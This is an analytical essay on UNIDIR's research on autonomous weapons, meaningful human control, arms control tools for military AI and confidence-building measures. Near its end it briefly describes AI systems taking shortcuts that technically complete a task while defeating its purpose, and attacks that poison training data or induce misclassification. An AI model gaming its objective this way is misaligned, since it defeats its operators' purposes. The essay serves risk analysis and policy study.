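# UNIDIR on autonomous weapons, military AI and the limits of arms control

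## UNIDIR and its papers on autonomy in weapons, 2014–2018

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), based in Geneva, studies weapons, disarmament and security. It is an autonomous institute within the United Nations and depends on voluntary contributions from governments and foundations. Its reports do not state UN policy. The papers of 2014–2018 name no authors, and the institute takes sole responsibility for the views in them. Later reports present the views of their named authors.

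Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or military behaviour, including measures that make states' conduct more open and predictable. Some limits are treaties that bind the states that join them, and others are voluntary. Both kinds need verification, which means checking whether the parties comply.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) bans or restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. It is a short framework treaty with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. In the spring of 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on "lethal autonomous robots", and the CCW's members took up the subject. They met on 13–16 May 2014, in what the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2014) describes as the first multilateral meeting on it. The choice of forum turned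 a question about human rights and ethics largely into one about the laws of war. Informal talks ran until 2016. According to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that December, in which state delegations work on one subject, with a first session in November 2017.

### Autonomous in doing what?

UNIDIR started its own project in 2013 and lists nine papers up to 2018. Most are titled *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, with different subtitles. Kerstin Vignard is listed as a contributor from the first paper to the ninth.

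In a footnote to *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), UNIDIR explains that it chose "technologies" for the title as the broadest word available, covering robots, machines, weapons and weapon systems. The choice reflects UNIDIR's view that autonomy is a characteristic of a function, such as navigating or choosing a target, and not of an object as a whole. A drone may fly itself home but leave every firing decision to a person, and operators may be able to switch a function's autonomy on and off. The question of whether a weapon is autonomous can therefore be answered only for a specific function.

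Existing labels were little help. The Royal Air Force described its Brimstone anti-tank missile as "fully autonomous", and observers could not agree whether a person approves each shot by C-RAM, a gun system that destroys incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Whether people accept a system seems to depend on a mix of variables. UNIDIR listed seven, including the predictability of the system's actions, the precision of its sensors and the bounds on where it operates. The US Navy's Phalanx guns have defended ships since 1980 with very little human control in real time, and few people have objected. The guns are used defensively against missiles, over fairly empty water. The same hardware with the same degree of autonomy would get a different reception in a crowded city.

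A treaty must name what it bans, which is difficult if engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon. Landmines and cluster munitions are objects that a treaty can describe, but a treaty on autonomous weapons would have to name a function, a condition of use or a duty on the human user. In 2014 UNIDIR stated a slightly narrower concern, that if states adopted a technical definition early, it would be easy to get round later. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2014) warned campaigners that a wide prohibition would deter governments that think they would lose something militarily essential, and that there would be no treaty without those governments.

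### Meaningful human control

If the weapon is a poor thing to regulate, the person using it may be a better one. The British NGO Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty provision on legal reviews of new weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control". Before the first CCW meeting, Article 36 (2014) argued to delegates that existing law presupposes that people control when, where and how weapons are used, and that growing autonomy may erode this control. The second paper in UNIDIR's series, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), examines the idea of meaningful human control closely.

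The institute saw several advantages in framing the discussion around control. Diplomats without engineers on staff can take part, and the discussion does not become outdated with each technical advance. The idea fits international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which makes people responsible for attacks. It also leaves room for ethics, which tends to get little attention in purely legal or technical talks.

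Proponents of "meaningful human control" disagree about what humans should control. Article 36 meant each individual attack. Others dropped "individual attacks" and spoke of control over weapon systems, or over "critical functions", the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s term for acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. "Meaningful" is subjective, and people disagree even more deeply about "control". Some think an operator must take every decision to attack, while others think designers can exercise enough control in advance by building a weapon that behaves reliably and predictably. The second reading permits much of what the first forbids, so two governments can endorse the phrase while agreeing on very little.

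Keeping weapons under human control also posed practical difficulties. Militaries want autonomy most where communications fail or an enemy jams them, which is where human control is weakest. In a conflict between equally advanced opponents, machines may make decisions faster than people can follow. Paul Scharre, an analyst whom UNIDIR cites, had noticed that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards that delegates heard in May 2014.

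UNIDIR considered ways to define control more specifically, such as limits on area, time or type of target, and had doubts about most of them. Time limits have precedents. The Hague Convention of 1907 restricts how long an unanchored sea mine may stay live, and a CCW protocol does the same for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. But an operator could reactivate a system whenever its time ran out, and UNIDIR asked how anyone would verify that a machine beyond radio range had stopped acting on its own.

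Two rival ideas were circulating at the CCW. One was to ask only whether a weapon's compliance with IHL is predictable. Engineers can measure that before deployment, at least in theory, but tests differ from battlefields, and the approach assumes that existing law already covers every ethical objection. The other was to require that a human being intend each killing, which leads to an argument over whether the programmer's or the commander's intent counts. UNIDIR thought that meaningful human control could include both ideas. It added that IHL treaties don't define "unnecessary suffering" either, so a vague central term need not make a norm fail. This is a fair point, but lawyers who argue about unnecessary suffering agree that weapons cause it, whereas states had not agreed on what humans were supposed to control. UNIDIR itself concluded that the concept gave people a way to discuss the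 problem but did not solve it.

### Six definitions and one munition

By 2017 the CCW's members had asked their new GGE to consider a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The sixth paper, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), is a primer for that group and distinguishes three approaches to defining these weapons.

A technology-centred definition describes a physical object by its specifications, as the CCW has usually done. Such a definition quickly becomes outdated, and it is hard to apply to machines whose use can change. UNIDIR's best example is a self-driving supply convoy with a gun for self-defence. The convoy has the sensors, computing and weapon of an autonomous weapon system, but the definition could exclude it because nobody designed it primarily as a weapon. The definition can also exclude a combination of parts that can select and attack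 targets together if no single part can do both.

Human-centred definitions start from what the user does, and share the merits of meaningful human control as a concept. Their weaknesses are that automation changes the user's job, often for the worse, and that evaluators find it hard to test a system that includes a person. Under the third approach, the functional one, a weapon is autonomous if it performs certain tasks by itself, above all selecting and attacking targets. This definition is simple and does not depend on any particular technology. It also covers weapons that armies already own, which some states consider a defect.

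The Harpy, a loitering munition, was in service by 2014. It is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area, detects the signal of one type of radar and dives on the source. No human has to approve the specific target. UNIDIR did not test the proposed definitions against this kind of weapon, but its descriptions of them are detailed enough for readers to do so.

| Proposed by | What makes a weapon autonomous | The radar-hunting munition |
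|---|---|---|
| ICRC | It selects and attacks targets without human intervention | In |
| Switzerland | It takes over, fully or partly, tasks that IHL governs in the use of force | In |
| United States | Once active, it selects and engages targets with no further human input | In, unless choosing the radar type and the area counts as selecting the target |
| Netherlands | It selects and engages targets that fit preset criteria, and no human can stop the attack after launch | In without an abort link, out with one |
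| France | It has no human supervision and no link to the chain of command, and probably learns | Out |
| United Kingdom | It understands higher-level intent and direction | Out |

The French and British definitions both exclude a munition that matches a signal against a stored pattern. It does not understand anyone's intent, as the British definition requires, and France considers it automatic because it follows a criterion that people set beforehand. UNIDIR also took "lethal" in the French definition to mean human targets, which would be a second reason to exclude a weapon aimed at radars. UNIDIR doubted that anyone could test whether a weapon "understands" a commander. Definitions this demanding cover only future weapons, so a ban based on them would not affect today's arsenals. The Dutch government said it saw no reason why a state would want a weapon that fit its own narrow category.

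Switzerland's definition has the opposite fault. Computers now do some part of the targeting work for most weapons, so nearly everything is in. (Dutch and Swiss money had helped to start the series, which did not spare either government's definition from criticism in 2017.)

The American case is the most instructive because it depends on the meaning of "select". Under the Pentagon's 2012 directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if a human has selected the individual targets or the specific group of targets. It is unclear whether a commander who sends a munition after "radars of this type, in this valley" has selected them. UNIDIR observed that, if so, weapons would rarely count as autonomous, since commanders usually know what they want to hit. There would also be a temptation to widen the class of targets to "vehicles" or even "all military aged men", while the decision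 formally remained human. The ICRC's "select" has the same ambiguity, since a person who loads the target library has selected something, but not the particular radar attacked on a given day.

The ICRC accepts that its definition covers weapons in service, including certain loitering munitions, and it intends the definition to be neutral about which are lawful. Its adviser Neil Davison explains in the UNODA volume why the ICRC is still worried about some of them. If a weapon roams a wide area for a long time with no supervision or contact, the commander who launched it does not know exactly where or when it will strike. Yet IHL requires that commander to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. An anti-radar munition detects the same signal from a radar on an empty hill as from one beside a block of flats, although the expected harm to civilians is different.

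UNIDIR proposed taking the three approaches in order. States would first agree on the role they want humans to keep, then identify the tasks where autonomy puts that role in doubt, and only then discuss technology. They would also define the category broadly and decide later which part of it needs rules, so that including a system in the category would not imply that anyone had done wrong. Some of this reached the GGE, which, according to UNIDIR (2021), considered tying the definition of autonomy to the human element instead of to technical characteristics.

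Even if states agreed on a definition, they would still need a way to verify compliance. UNIDIR complained in 2017 that the talks had neglected verification, and pointed to the Biological Weapons Convention, where negotiations on a verification mechanism broke down. The materials were dual-use, with both civilian and military purposes, and key states did not want to restrain their industries or expose commercial secrets. The private sector developing autonomy is even larger, and some governments already feared that rules on weapons would deny them access to the civilian technology.

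### Failures nobody intends

The fifth paper, UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), covers cases where a weapon does not do what its makers and users want, whereas most of that debate assumes that it roughly does. The paper draws on Charles Perrow's work on "normal accidents".

The mechanism requires a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, many parts share connections, so when something goes wrong, operators cannot easily tell which part is at fault. In a tightly coupled system, there is no slack, so whatever happens in one part directly affects the next. A trivial fault can therefore spread before anyone has located it. Feedback loops form that are missing from the operators' understanding of the system, and people tend to disbelieve evidence that contradicts their understanding.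 At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators rejected some instrument readings that seemed impossible given how they understood the plant.

Backups may make matters worse, because each one adds a part that can interact with the others, makes the system less transparent, and encourages people to take risks. A human supervisor is also a kind of backup, and the paper casts doubt on the hopes that diplomats had placed in human control. Automation often makes operators' jobs harder, because they must work out what the machine is doing, with less awareness of the situation and little time to intervene. UNIDIR feared that these operators would become "designated scapegoats" for systems they could not reasonably understand.

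A more optimistic school, high reliability theory, holds that good organisation can make even very hazardous technology extremely safe, and cites aircraft carriers and air traffic control. UNIDIR answered that safety competes with other military aims. A commander may prefer radio silence to the ability to shut a weapon down, and will not want the weapon to be so predictable that the enemy can plan around it. The enemy is also trying to make it fail. Autonomous systems on opposing sides might also trigger each other, much as trading algorithms have done in financial "flash crashes". The evidence comes from reactors, space shuttles and autopilots. UNIDIR said that few if any weapons that could be called autonomous in a general sense were yet in the field, so the paper's case rests on mechanism and analogy, with no record of such weapons' performance to check it against.

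UNIDIR's 2018 paper *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* defines bias as any deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, legal or moral. An algorithm can therefore meet one standard while failing another. The five sources of bias it identifies include training data that doesn't match the place of use, since even a difference in soil can disrupt a machine's perception. An algorithm may also use information it should ignore, or rely on built-in assumptions, such as how common an object is, because there were too few examples to learn from. Bias can also arise when a commander sends a system that works on open ground into a dense city.

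The fifth source is users misunderstanding how a system works. Suppose a system fires on any ship that crosses a line, but its commander believes it distinguishes friend from enemy. It will sink a friendly ship that strays over the line and ignore a hostile one just outside, even though it is working as designed.

Developers cannot eliminate bias, and often use one bias to offset another. UNIDIR remarked that arguably only a random number generator would have none. The sources of bias matter for arms control because traditional rules cover the weapon and its intended use, whereas UNIDIR traced much of the bias to a system's history: where the data came from, what setting the developers had in mind and how the army trained its commanders. Two munitions that look identical to an inspector could therefore behave differently. States might also miss the bias in the legal reviews they carry out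 on their own new weapons.

The other four papers are more like supplements. In a 2015 paper, UNIDIR argued that ethics and social values are close to the core of the debate, because legal and technical discussion alone will not produce the prudence that policy needs. In its maritime paper of the same year, UNIDIR noted that experts expected fully autonomous weapons to appear first at sea, where there is less clutter, and found that policy-makers had paid the sea little attention. The cyber paper (2017) covers the new vulnerabilities that arise when cyber operations interact with autonomous physical weapons. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018) introduces AI and machine learning to readers without a technical background.

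### What UNIDIR recommended, and the complaint about delay

In its papers on framing, control and definitions, the institute did not endorse a ban, a treaty text or a single definition. It had said at the outset that it wanted to supply "insights and conceptual frameworks" instead of specific policy recommendations, and its advice was mainly about which questions to ask and in what order. It did not review the tools of arms control until 2020.

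The 2016 paper on accidents went furthest towards policy. UNIDIR set out one option as a precautionary prohibition or moratorium, under which those who want such weapons would have to show that they are safe. It suggested borrowing the "general-purpose criterion" of the biological and chemical weapons treaties, which prohibit a purpose and so do not need a complete list of substances. This is a real answer to the problem of defining what to ban, and it deserved more than the half-sentence it received. UNIDIR thought a prohibition unlikely. Its alternatives were technical standards with verification procedures or, failing that, putting accidents on the CCW's agenda.

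Critics often complain that a long debate over definitions uses up time while the weapons arrive. By October 2017, 19 states had called for a pre-emptive ban without waiting for an agreed definition. Amandeep Gill, the Indian diplomat who chaired the GGE, wanted it to establish the facts and a common understanding of concepts first, and to explore policy options "in the next stage". UNIDIR had warned in 2016 that governments that waited for a definitive picture before acting could bring about the harm they might have prevented.

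UNIDIR's 2017 primer argues, in effect, that states should discuss definitions before they start drafting. Each definition reflects some concerns and leaves others out, so states that skip this discussion will have the same dispute during drafting. Taking the questions in the right order would save time, and separating a broad category from a narrower set of rules would let cautious governments take part.

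This reduces confusion but does much less to overcome states' interests. UNIDIR conceded that political and strategic motives would drive the discussion, and that some states seemed to avoid a wide definition for fear of casting doubt on weapons they already had or would soon have. A government that stocks radar-hunting munitions can understand how the French definition differs from the ICRC's and still have reason to prefer the French one, however carefully the chair arranges the agenda. The CCW's members were still discussing the subject in 2026.

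## The 2020 review of arms control tools for military AI

UNIDIR's first review of arms control tools, *Modernizing Arms Control* (2020), examined what the familiar tools could do about decision support systems, software that is not itself a weapon but analyses, predicts or recommends for a human commander. Giacomo Persi Paoli, a former Italian naval officer who led the institute's work on technology, wrote it with Kerstin Vignard, who had run the institute's project on autonomy. Their co-authors were David Danks, a philosopher who studies machine learning, and Paul Meyer, once Canada's disarmament ambassador in Geneva.

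### Software that advises

Armies use AI for logistics and translation, much as companies do, and they also build it into weapons, which diplomats were already discussing. Between these uses is decision-support software, which may pick out vehicles in drone footage, predict an adversary's next move or suggest targets. Arms control experts had paid it little attention, mainly because a person always makes the decision. Persi Paoli and colleagues were not very reassured by this, because an army can quickly add such software to its existing routines without the testing and oversight that a weapon gets, and an officer who does not know the software's limits may act on a bad classification.

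Some of the tasks have no clear right answer. Whether behaviour counts as "hostile" depends on who is watching and what they know of local customs, but the software returns only a label. Users may trust its output too much, or reject it only because a machine produced it. An enemy can also trick the software. Researchers had made one image classifier label a plastic turtle as a rifle, and had put tape on a stop sign so that another classified it as a yield sign.

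This choice of subject is still relevant. In its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares points to "Lavender" and "Gospel", targeting tools that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. They count as decision support because a person must formally approve the targets. Ploughshares fears that this approval becomes a rubber stamp and thinks international discussions still neglect the problem.

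Persi Paoli and colleagues judged the tools against four objectives. *Stability* means removing incentives to strike first and preventing accidental war or escalation. *Safety* means reducing the risks of military operations, and *legality* means keeping those operations compatible with international law. *Efficacy* means giving states enough incentive to apply the controls, so that their conduct changes.

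AI makes safety and stability harder to separate. Planners used to treat accidents as a safety problem and escalation as a government's choice. If commanders delegate judgement to software they do not understand, an accident can itself be an unintended escalation. The review's example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms bought and resold shares, some for one cent and some for $100,000, and US stocks lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes. UNIDIR had made the same comparison in 2016 for weapons on opposing sides, and the review extends it to systems within one force or alliance. The analogy fits autonomous weapons better than decision-support systems, because the trading algorithms placed their own orders. It applies to decision support only to the extent that officers approve whatever the software recommends.

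### Treaties and legal review

Arms control treaties have mostly dealt with specific weapons, partly because inspectors can monitor physical objects. Digital technology had not fitted this pattern well. States had discussed information security at the UN since a Russian-sponsored resolution in 1998, but two decades later they still had no binding agreement and no definition of a cyber weapon. They had affirmed that existing international law applies to digital technology, and in 2015 they accepted 11 voluntary norms. Persi Paoli and colleagues concluded from this record that states would not negotiate a single treaty on military AI in the foreseeable future.

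The 2020 review proposed extending an existing treaty to cover decision support systems. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977, though the review gives 1997) obliges each member to check that any new weapon, means or method of warfare complies with international law. If states agreed that decision support systems count as "means or methods", this duty would apply to them too.

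This is the most practical idea in the paper, because it needs no new treaty and does not depend on defining an autonomous weapon. It also has serious limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. States usually keep their weapons reviews secret. AI is more sensitive to its surroundings than older equipment, so a system that tests well in one place may not perform well in another. Civilian developers deal with this through extensive field trials, such as testing self-driving cars on city streets, but armies often cannot do the same. The paper expresses the hope that experienced states will share their methods. But each state would still be judging its own weapons, and the United States, India and Israel have never joined the protocol.

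### Export controls, from software to chips

Export controls require deciding exactly what to restrict. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate controls on sensitive dual-use goods, added intrusion software to its lists in 2013, partly because governments could use it to abuse human rights. The wording was so broad that it hampered legitimate security research and threatened to cover penetration-testing tools, which specialists use to break into systems so that they can find and repair weak points. In December 2019 the members tightened controls on software for offensive military cyber operations, despite objections from companies and technical experts.

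Persi Paoli and colleagues thought controls on algorithms would be hard to enforce. They suggested instead regulating specific applications, AI chips, the equipment used to make the chips, or cloud infrastructure. They quoted a warning from Carrick Flynn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, that governments should control the equipment before the chips. A country that can buy the equipment but not the chips is likely to build its own chip industry.

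The United States has since tried all three kinds of hardware control. In 2020 it cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the use of American manufacturing equipment, as Scharre and Lamberth describe in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that on 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that advanced chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer itself is.

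Chinese companies could still use such chips remotely, in data centres abroad. The department announced an interim rule against this on 16 November 2026. It restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in arms-embargoed countries and adds a licence requirement for five more countries, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Wang (2026) reported in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* that the Commerce Secretary has wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards.

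So hardware can be controlled, at least by a country with a strong position in the supply chain, although the United States has had to deal with subsidiaries and then with remote access after restricting direct sales. With these controls, one state denies a technology to a rival without accepting any limit on its own forces, so they are not arms control in the sense of agreed limits. Scharre and Lamberth thought export controls might make AI easier to regulate later by keeping the number of chip producers small. They also saw, as Flynn had, that the controls could push the excluded country to make its own chips.

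### Rules at home, switches and standards

A national directive is a government's instruction to its own armed forces and suppliers. It can define terms, assign responsibility at each stage from development to use, and set conditions that every system must meet. Persi Paoli and colleagues drew on the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, the first public one of its kind, which influenced both the CCW talks and other states' positions. They suggested that the CCW could draft a model directive for governments to adapt, with a review every five years or so. A directive binds only the government that issues it, and that government can rewrite it. Its weaknesses can also spread along with its good practice, as happened when the Pentagon's unclear use of "select" became part of the international argument over definitions.

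Technical controls act on the software itself. Under a recall scheme like those for cars, a supplier that found a fault would have to withdraw the application and block its use until a patch was ready. But a system that keeps learning from new data keeps changing, so the supplier would have to monitor it constantly, and few armed forces would let a company watch their operations. Built-in switches could make a system return to base, abort a mission or shut down. Stress does not affect an automatic switch, but the switch works only if the system notices that a sensor has failed or that its surroundings have changed. The authors therefore wanted human operators to be able to use the switches too, which requires a radio link that commanders may prefer to do without.

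Of the tools they reviewed, Persi Paoli and colleagues were most hopeful about norms and standards. In 2019 the CCW's members had endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Persi Paoli and colleagues called the principles the most significant multilateral achievement on AI so far, and thought that states could extend them to decision support. There were, however, few other achievements to compare them with. Germany described the principles as a "politically binding regulation", but Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, counts only five that are legal in nature and none that refers to ethics.

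Technical standards could be more precise tools. In a crisis, one government could tell another that a system meets a known standard for explainability, and both would understand what that meant. Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began as voluntary, and some countries later made them legal or commercial requirements. None of the standards was mature enough in 2020 to certify military decision support. The authors suggested that certification might involve mock attacks on the system, training for the whole chain of command, written terms of acceptable use, and new checks whenever the software or its environment changes.

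The remaining tool is the confidence-building measure (CBM), a voluntary step such as exchanging information or opening a hotline. UNIDIR later devoted a separate project to CBMs.

### The verification problem

Missiles are the easy case for verification. Inspectors can control access to sites, monitor transfers and check inventories, much as an accountant would.

The same chemical or microbe can be used for a vaccine or a weapon, so even a complete count would not show its purpose. Inspectors instead assess where the risk lies and make enough spot checks to be statistically meaningful. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up an expert group, VEREX, which evaluated 21 possible measures and found that combining some of them would help to distinguish permitted from prohibited work. Persi Paoli and colleagues take such cases as proof that verification is difficult but possible where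 it rests on an established treaty. VEREX is poor evidence for this because the later negotiations on a verification mechanism broke down, as UNIDIR itself had pointed out in 2017. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a much better precedent, since it has a permanent organisation with hundreds of technical experts.

Software adds two obstacles. The first is that even the developers of a deep learning system often cannot explain its outputs, and at the time there was no agreed international standard for how explainable such a system should be. The second is that methods for examining these systems need close access, and armed forces prefer secrecy. The review calls the result a "double black box", meaning an opaque system inside an opaque organisation. Outside overseers who check the algorithms used in courts or child welfare are unlikely to get the same access to a military headquarters.

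Scharre and Lamberth point out that even if a state let inspectors in, it could update its software after the inspectors left, far more easily than it could build more missiles. They consider four ways to check compliance with an agreement on military AI in general, but fewer options are available for decision support.

| What others would check | Main weakness | For decision support |
|---|---|---|
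| The software, through intrusive inspections | Inspections may expose vulnerabilities, and the state can change the software afterwards | Possible, with the same weaknesses |
| Physical features, for example by banning all small armed drones | The ban covers simple systems as well as intelligent ones | No use, since there is no vehicle or warhead to measure |
| Visible behaviour, such as how uncrewed ships act near other vessels | An update can change the behaviour | Little use, since the advice stays inside headquarters |
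| Chips and large-scale computing | It depends on a concentrated chip industry, and more efficient software may need less computing | Possible, but a chip does not show what it is used for |

Arms control does not always need formal verification. Scharre and Lamberth note that the 1925 Geneva Gas Protocol and the CCW have no inspection regime, and that states sometimes rely on their own intelligence. Each side must be able to see what the other is doing, by whatever means. This makes a rule about ships or drones more plausible than the 2020 review implies, but it does not help much with software on a military server.

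### Was the forecast about treaties right?

States have still not negotiated a single treaty covering all military AI, so the forecast has held, but it was an easy one to make. Scharre and Lamberth compare a rule of "no AI" in warfare to a decision in the late 19th century to have "no industrialization". Persi Paoli and colleagues barely address the harder question of whether states could agree on a narrower treaty. They move directly from a comprehensive treaty to new uses for existing ones.

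Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich who is sympathetic to the campaign for regulation, argues that a treaty on autonomy in weapons is difficult but feasible. In Sauer's view, counting and capping weapons will not work, because nobody can tell from the outside how much a weapon depends on a person. A treaty could instead oblige states to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, whatever hardware they use. Governments would first agree on common wording, then compare case studies of particular weapons and situations, and then set minimum standards of control that vary with the weapon, the target and the setting. Sauer is hopeful because great powers have accepted limits on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons once they saw a danger to all of them.

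Sauer nevertheless expected no more than "soft law" from the CCW, such as a political declaration, and thought the talks might collapse. Sauer and UNIDIR's authors therefore disagree little about the short term. But Sauer wants soft law as a step towards a binding rule, whereas they recommend it mainly because it is attainable. Sauer also concentrates on the last steps of an attack, selecting and engaging the target, and leaves aside the earlier ones, so the argument does not show that a treaty on decision support is feasible.

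Limits on specific uses have historically worked better than limits on whole technologies. In the cases Scharre and Lamberth examine, the ban on blinding lasers has held, while attempts to restrain submarine warfare and the bombing of cities failed. Rules tend to last when the weapon is not decisive, the line is as simple as "no gas", and few countries have to agree. For new technology, it helps to regulate the purpose. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Armies now routinely use ammunition that violates its literal terms, but they have generally not used bullets intended to explode inside the body, which the declaration was meant to prevent. More recently, Badman and Rajan (2025) argued in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* for regulating one class of weapons, those that use AI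 for targeting or battlefield decisions.

A footnote to the 2020 review contains an obvious candidate for a narrow limit, on AI in nuclear command and control. Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, wanted AI almost everywhere in the US military but hesitated over its use there. *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that existing initiatives on AI and nuclear weapons have concentrated on human control over nuclear decisions, and that no dedicated framework exists. An adversary probably could not tell whether a state was observing such a limit, as Scharre and Lamberth warn, so it would rest largely on trust even if generals favoured it.

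Persi Paoli and colleagues were right that states adopt softer tools more readily. They say less about whether these tools change what states do, which is their own test of efficacy, and they concede that voluntary measures are hard to verify and enforce. They argue that talk of an "AI arms race" encourages secrecy and hasty deployment, whereas a shared interest in reliable, explainable systems would give governments and companies a reason to cooperate, and that a few like-minded states could start. Armies do want software that works, but the measures would begin where they matter least, because like-minded states are not the ones most likely to escalate against each other.

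Governments disagree about whether modest steps help or hinder a treaty. Some fear that a weak outcome will close off stronger regulation, while others see it as one stage in building a norm, according to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. The cyber talks offer some support to the first group, since 11 voluntary norms had not led to a binding agreement by the time of the review. The ISO standards that became legal requirements support the second, although a national government imposed those on companies under its jurisdiction, and no comparable authority exists over states.

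### Exercises on human control

Meanwhile, UNIDIR was attempting something close to Sauer's comparison of cases. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) summarises six regional exercises held between September 2020 and June 2021 with 198 experts from 75 countries. The participants worked through four scenarios, all set on land in a war between two states, which differed in their targets and risks to civilians. They divided each attack into steps: finding the target, tracking it, making final checks, firing and assessing the result. For each step they chose one of four levels of control, from an operator who does everything to a machine that acts without supervision. Technical experts judged what was feasible, military experts what was useful and lawyers what was permissible.

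The right level of control turned out to depend on the system, the doctrine and rules for its use, the operation and its surroundings, its military advantage over other available weapons, and the applicable law. This supports Sauer's view that no single standard will fit every case. It also makes it harder to write the kind of short, clear rule that has lasted best.

The exercises excluded decision support software, although Persi Paoli had just urged diplomats to pay attention to it. After a pilot run, UNIDIR had also excluded the earlier stages of targeting, in which commanders approve targets and estimate the harm to civilians. It planned separate exercises on those stages.

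## Confidence-building measures for AI, from 2023

Ioana Puscas, an AI researcher at UNIDIR, wrote the main papers of the institute's project on CBMs, starting with a short framing paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022). Puscas called a blanket ban on AI unrealistic and expected the CCW talks to leave some risks of military AI uncovered, whatever their outcome. In Puscas's view, CBMs could not replace treaties but could help states manage risks and make their intentions clear.

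The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) had already suggested standards for sharing information and giving notice about AI-enabled systems, because every country has an interest in preventing unintended war. Puscas wanted to know which measures the UN's members would accept.

### From the hotline to Helsinki

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) change what one government knows about another. They do not address the causes of a conflict, and most do not limit weapons. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a longer 2024 report by Puscas that reuses the title, traces modern CBMs to the Cold War. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link between their leaders, with one telegraph circuit by wire and another by radio. The link removed no missiles, but it let a leader who saw something alarming ask about it before reacting. The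 two countries used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973.

In the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted some military activities in international waters and promised to give notice of naval exercises. A captain who knows about an exercise in advance has less reason to mistake it for an attack. The term "confidence-building measure" entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to voluntarily announce major military activities, exchange information about them and let other states observe them. Among later European agreements, the Stockholm Document of 1986 included measures that others could verify, and the Vienna Document of 1990 provided for on-site inspections and yearly exchanges of military information.

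In all these cases the other side could check at least part of what it was told. Ships are visible, and neighbours would soon notice if an army announced a small exercise and then moved 40,000 troops. Military software is much harder to check, as the 2020 review found, so CBMs for AI have to rely more on what states report about themselves.

In the framing paper, Puscas noted that governments are sometimes more willing to join and comply with confidence-building measures because they are voluntary. Governments may also apply only the parts they like, deceive each other, or drop a measure when domestic politics change. However, states have reacted sternly when a government suddenly abandoned a practice it had kept up for decades, such as reporting on its nuclear activities.

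### What could go wrong

Puscas thought states needed a common vocabulary for the risks of AI before they discussed measures. *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) sorts these risks into two clusters, the risks of the technology itself and the risks it poses to global security. A shorter version, *AI Risks Taxonomy* (Puscas, 2023), gives examples of each.

The first cluster covers safety, cybersecurity and human–machine interaction. Safety failures happen without any attack. A system may cope badly with new conditions, or find a shortcut that technically completes the task but defeats its purpose. It may also learn a false connection; for example, an uncrewed vehicle on watch duty might encounter trees near a warehouse and learn to associate the two.

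Cyberattacks on AI can extract information about a model, corrupt its training data or inputs, or slow it down until it is useless. Attackers can make a drone misclassify targets without reaching the drone itself, by breaking into the model at the company that developed it. Such attacks often take less expertise than building the model did.

Human–machine interaction can go wrong even when the equipment works. In the early 2000s, American Patriot missile batteries hit friendly forces without a technical failure. Operators trusted the system too much, and its interface was poorly designed.

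The second cluster is about relations between states:

- Miscalculation: software for intelligence or forecasting gives leaders a wrong picture of an adversary. Puscas warned that the consequences could be as devastating as those of autonomous weapons.
- Escalation: a conflict grows in scope or intensity. This can be accidental, as when someone uses a weapon incorrectly, or inadvertent, as when one side deliberately takes a step it considers harmless and the other side finds it unacceptable.
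- Proliferation: AI makes it easier to develop weapons, including biological and chemical ones, and AI software itself spreads across borders at little cost.

The categories interact. For instance, a hacker may exploit a safety flaw while an operator who trusts the system too much fails to notice the attack.

CBMs suit some of these risks better than others. If a drone strays into a neighbour's airspace during a crisis because its navigation failed, its owner can use a hotline to explain, but the hotline will not make the navigation more reliable. Openness can even harm cybersecurity, since a state that reports a weakness in its systems also tells attackers where to look. Puscas's 2023 report proposes no measures and sets no priorities among the risks, on the principle that states should shape CBMs themselves. Its taxonomy is therefore a good inventory of the risks but gives diplomats little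 help in choosing which ones to address.

### Lessons from other fields

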